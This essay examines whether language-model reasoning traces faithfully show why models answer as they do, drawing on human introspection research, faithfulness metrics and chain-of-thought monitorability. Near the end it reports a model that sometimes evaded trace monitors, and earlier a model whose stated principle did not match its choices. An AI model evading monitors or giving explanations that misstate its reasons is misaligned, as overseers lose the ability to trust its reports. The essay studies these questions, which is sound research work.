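People aren't reliable about their own reasons either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which participants explained what had influenced them. In one from 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord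 swinging as he walked around the room. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

When people were asked how they had thought of the solution, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described images of monkeys swinging from trees. Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint, even under persistent questioning. Before giving some participants that hint, Maier twirled a weight on a cord, which he had established did not help. These participants all credited the twirled weight and denied that the later hint had played any part.

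Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their responses by judging what would be a plausible cause, not by observing the process that led to the response. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, because common sense then happens to give the right answer.

Sophie's exit and Matthew's love of bananas are both highly noticeable and plausible causes. If models produce their reasons as Nisbett and Wilson think people do, their traces will name these cues whether or not the cues affected the answer. Reading traces is therefore a poor way to test them on false-belief stories. Maier's useless hint suggests a better test. One could add to the banana story that Matthew skipped breakfast. If deleting this sentence never changes the model's answer but changing "loves" to "hates" does, a trace that attributes the answer to Matthew's hunger repeats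 the mistake Maier's participants made.

The analogy fails because Maier's participants spoke after they had solved the problem, so nothing they said could have helped them solve it. A trace comes before the answer and remains in the context when the model writes it. The trace can be wrong about what prompted the model's reasoning and still produce the answer, as the argument about fish and cancer may have done. A researcher can also rerun a model on the same problem without the hint, but a person who has solved a problem cannot come to it fresh again.

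The evidence about people is also disputed. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenter expected. Even if people do explain their own behaviour poorly, that doesn't justify accepting poor explanations from a model whose trace is supposed to show why it answers correctly.

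### From one trace to a strategy

A reason that fits one answer may not be a rule that the model follows. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 decides whether a car should swerve. Going straight would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, killing the men.

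Anyone who read the first explanation would have predicted the opposite. Similarly, the sentence "Sophie didn't see the move, so her belief hasn't changed" in a trace seems to reflect a general rule about beliefs, but the model may apply that rule only to stories with a hidden object and a character who leaves.

Establishing that a model uses a strategy takes many stories. If the crossed test showed that the cue acted through the trace in each of ten randomly chosen stories, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that this happens in at least 74% of such stories. Thirty out of thirty would raise that lower bound to about 90%. Neither figure would apply to other kinds of stories, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that a model's reliance on its trace varies with how hard the question is. The sample would therefore need both easy first-order questions and hard attitude questions, with separate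 results for each.

### From answering to acting

A model may answer false-belief questions well, for the reasons in its trace, and still fail to use those reasons when it has to act. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call predicting another agent's behaviour "literal" theory of mind and adapting to it "functional" theory of mind. Most benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind, because people who can predict someone's behaviour normally use the prediction.

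The researchers had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured regret, the difference between the best possible score and the model's own. A model that picks each move equally often averages 0, so its regret is 1 per round. In separate prompts, they asked the models to predict the opponent's next move, then calculated the regret each model would have had if it had played the best reply to each prediction.

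| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| A simple learning program, for comparison | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 predicted what was coming almost perfectly but played about as well as random choice. Putting Mixtral's prediction into its prompt before it chose a move didn't help, and its regret was then 0.64. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a reasoning model, played nearly perfectly but predicted badly, so its predictions can't have guided its play.

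Riemer and colleagues tested old models on a very simple game, and they didn't test whether a written trace determined a move. Newer models may well play better. But the mismatch occurs in both directions, so it is hard to treat either ability as a stand-in for the other. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch a "knowing-doing gap". In the onion story, one could test action by asking the model to help Sophie cook dinner. A model that grounds its answer in her exit should also tell her, without being asked, that the onion has moved.

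### From a small model to a deployed system

Zhong and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on one family of tasks. The systems that most people use are larger and are trained on many tasks. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw traces, so outside researchers can't edit a trace and rerun the model as they can with Qwen2.5.

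Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that failures in smaller, open models may not carry over to the newest products. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed one well-known set of negative results as a quirk of models that are now obsolete. The same caution applies to positive results, so showing that a 7-billion-parameter model grounds its reasoning in the right cues may tell us little about whether GPT-6 Astra does.

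Results can't be reliably extrapolated from model size alone. Mayne and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models gave explanations that were steadily more useful for predicting their behaviour, but found no clear trend among the proprietary models. Someone would have to repeat the tests on the system in question, probably inside the company that runs it.

### Useful without being complete

One could object that these requirements are too strict, since a trace may be worth reading even if it leaves things out, just as a weather forecast is useful even if the forecaster can't explain the weather. Mayne and colleagues support this objection with data. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do on similar inputs, and they measure how much it helps.

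They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. Other language models then predicted each model's answer to a second case that differed in at most two features. They did so once with only the model's first answer and once with its explanation as well. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the predictors' accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is

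$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. Going from 70% to 79%, for example, scores 0.30. Across the 18 models, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The main results use explanations written for users, but reasoning traces led to the same conclusions.

This is real evidence of usefulness, and the comparison with a baseline matters. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes an earlier study in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it predicted behaviour. The paper also warns that readers may predict from their own knowledge of the world. Measuring only how much the explanation improves predictions largely removes that problem.

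The evidence for *self*-knowledge is weaker. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The replacements scored 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for the originals. A model's own explanations were consistently better, but those from another model, which could only guess at its reasons, provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Much of an explanation's usefulness therefore seems to come from giving sensible reasons for the answer.

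Averages also hide bad cases, such as the 5% to 15% of explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The average score was 0.43 on a diabetes dataset but only 0.06 on moral dilemmas like the one with the car. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case, and that the models they tested had no clear incentive to hide their reasons.

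Traces are also used for oversight, which needs its own measure. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) scores faithfulness by the same kind of prediction. It measures monitorability by making a change that alters the model's answer and checking whether a monitor that reads only the trace can detect the influence. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that success on one doesn't guarantee success on the other. A monitor can miss a problem in a perfectly faithful trace if the task is too hard for it to judge, so researchers should say which monitor they tested and against what baseline.

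Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade trace monitors, largely in tests where it was told to try.

The prediction test would be easy to run on the onion story. A predictor would read the trace for the version in which Sophie leaves and guess what the model answers when she stays. A trace containing "she didn't see the move, so she thinks it is in the box" should make that easy, even if the trace played no part in producing the answer. A correct prediction would therefore be enough for someone who only wants to anticipate the model's answers, but it wouldn't support the grounding claim.
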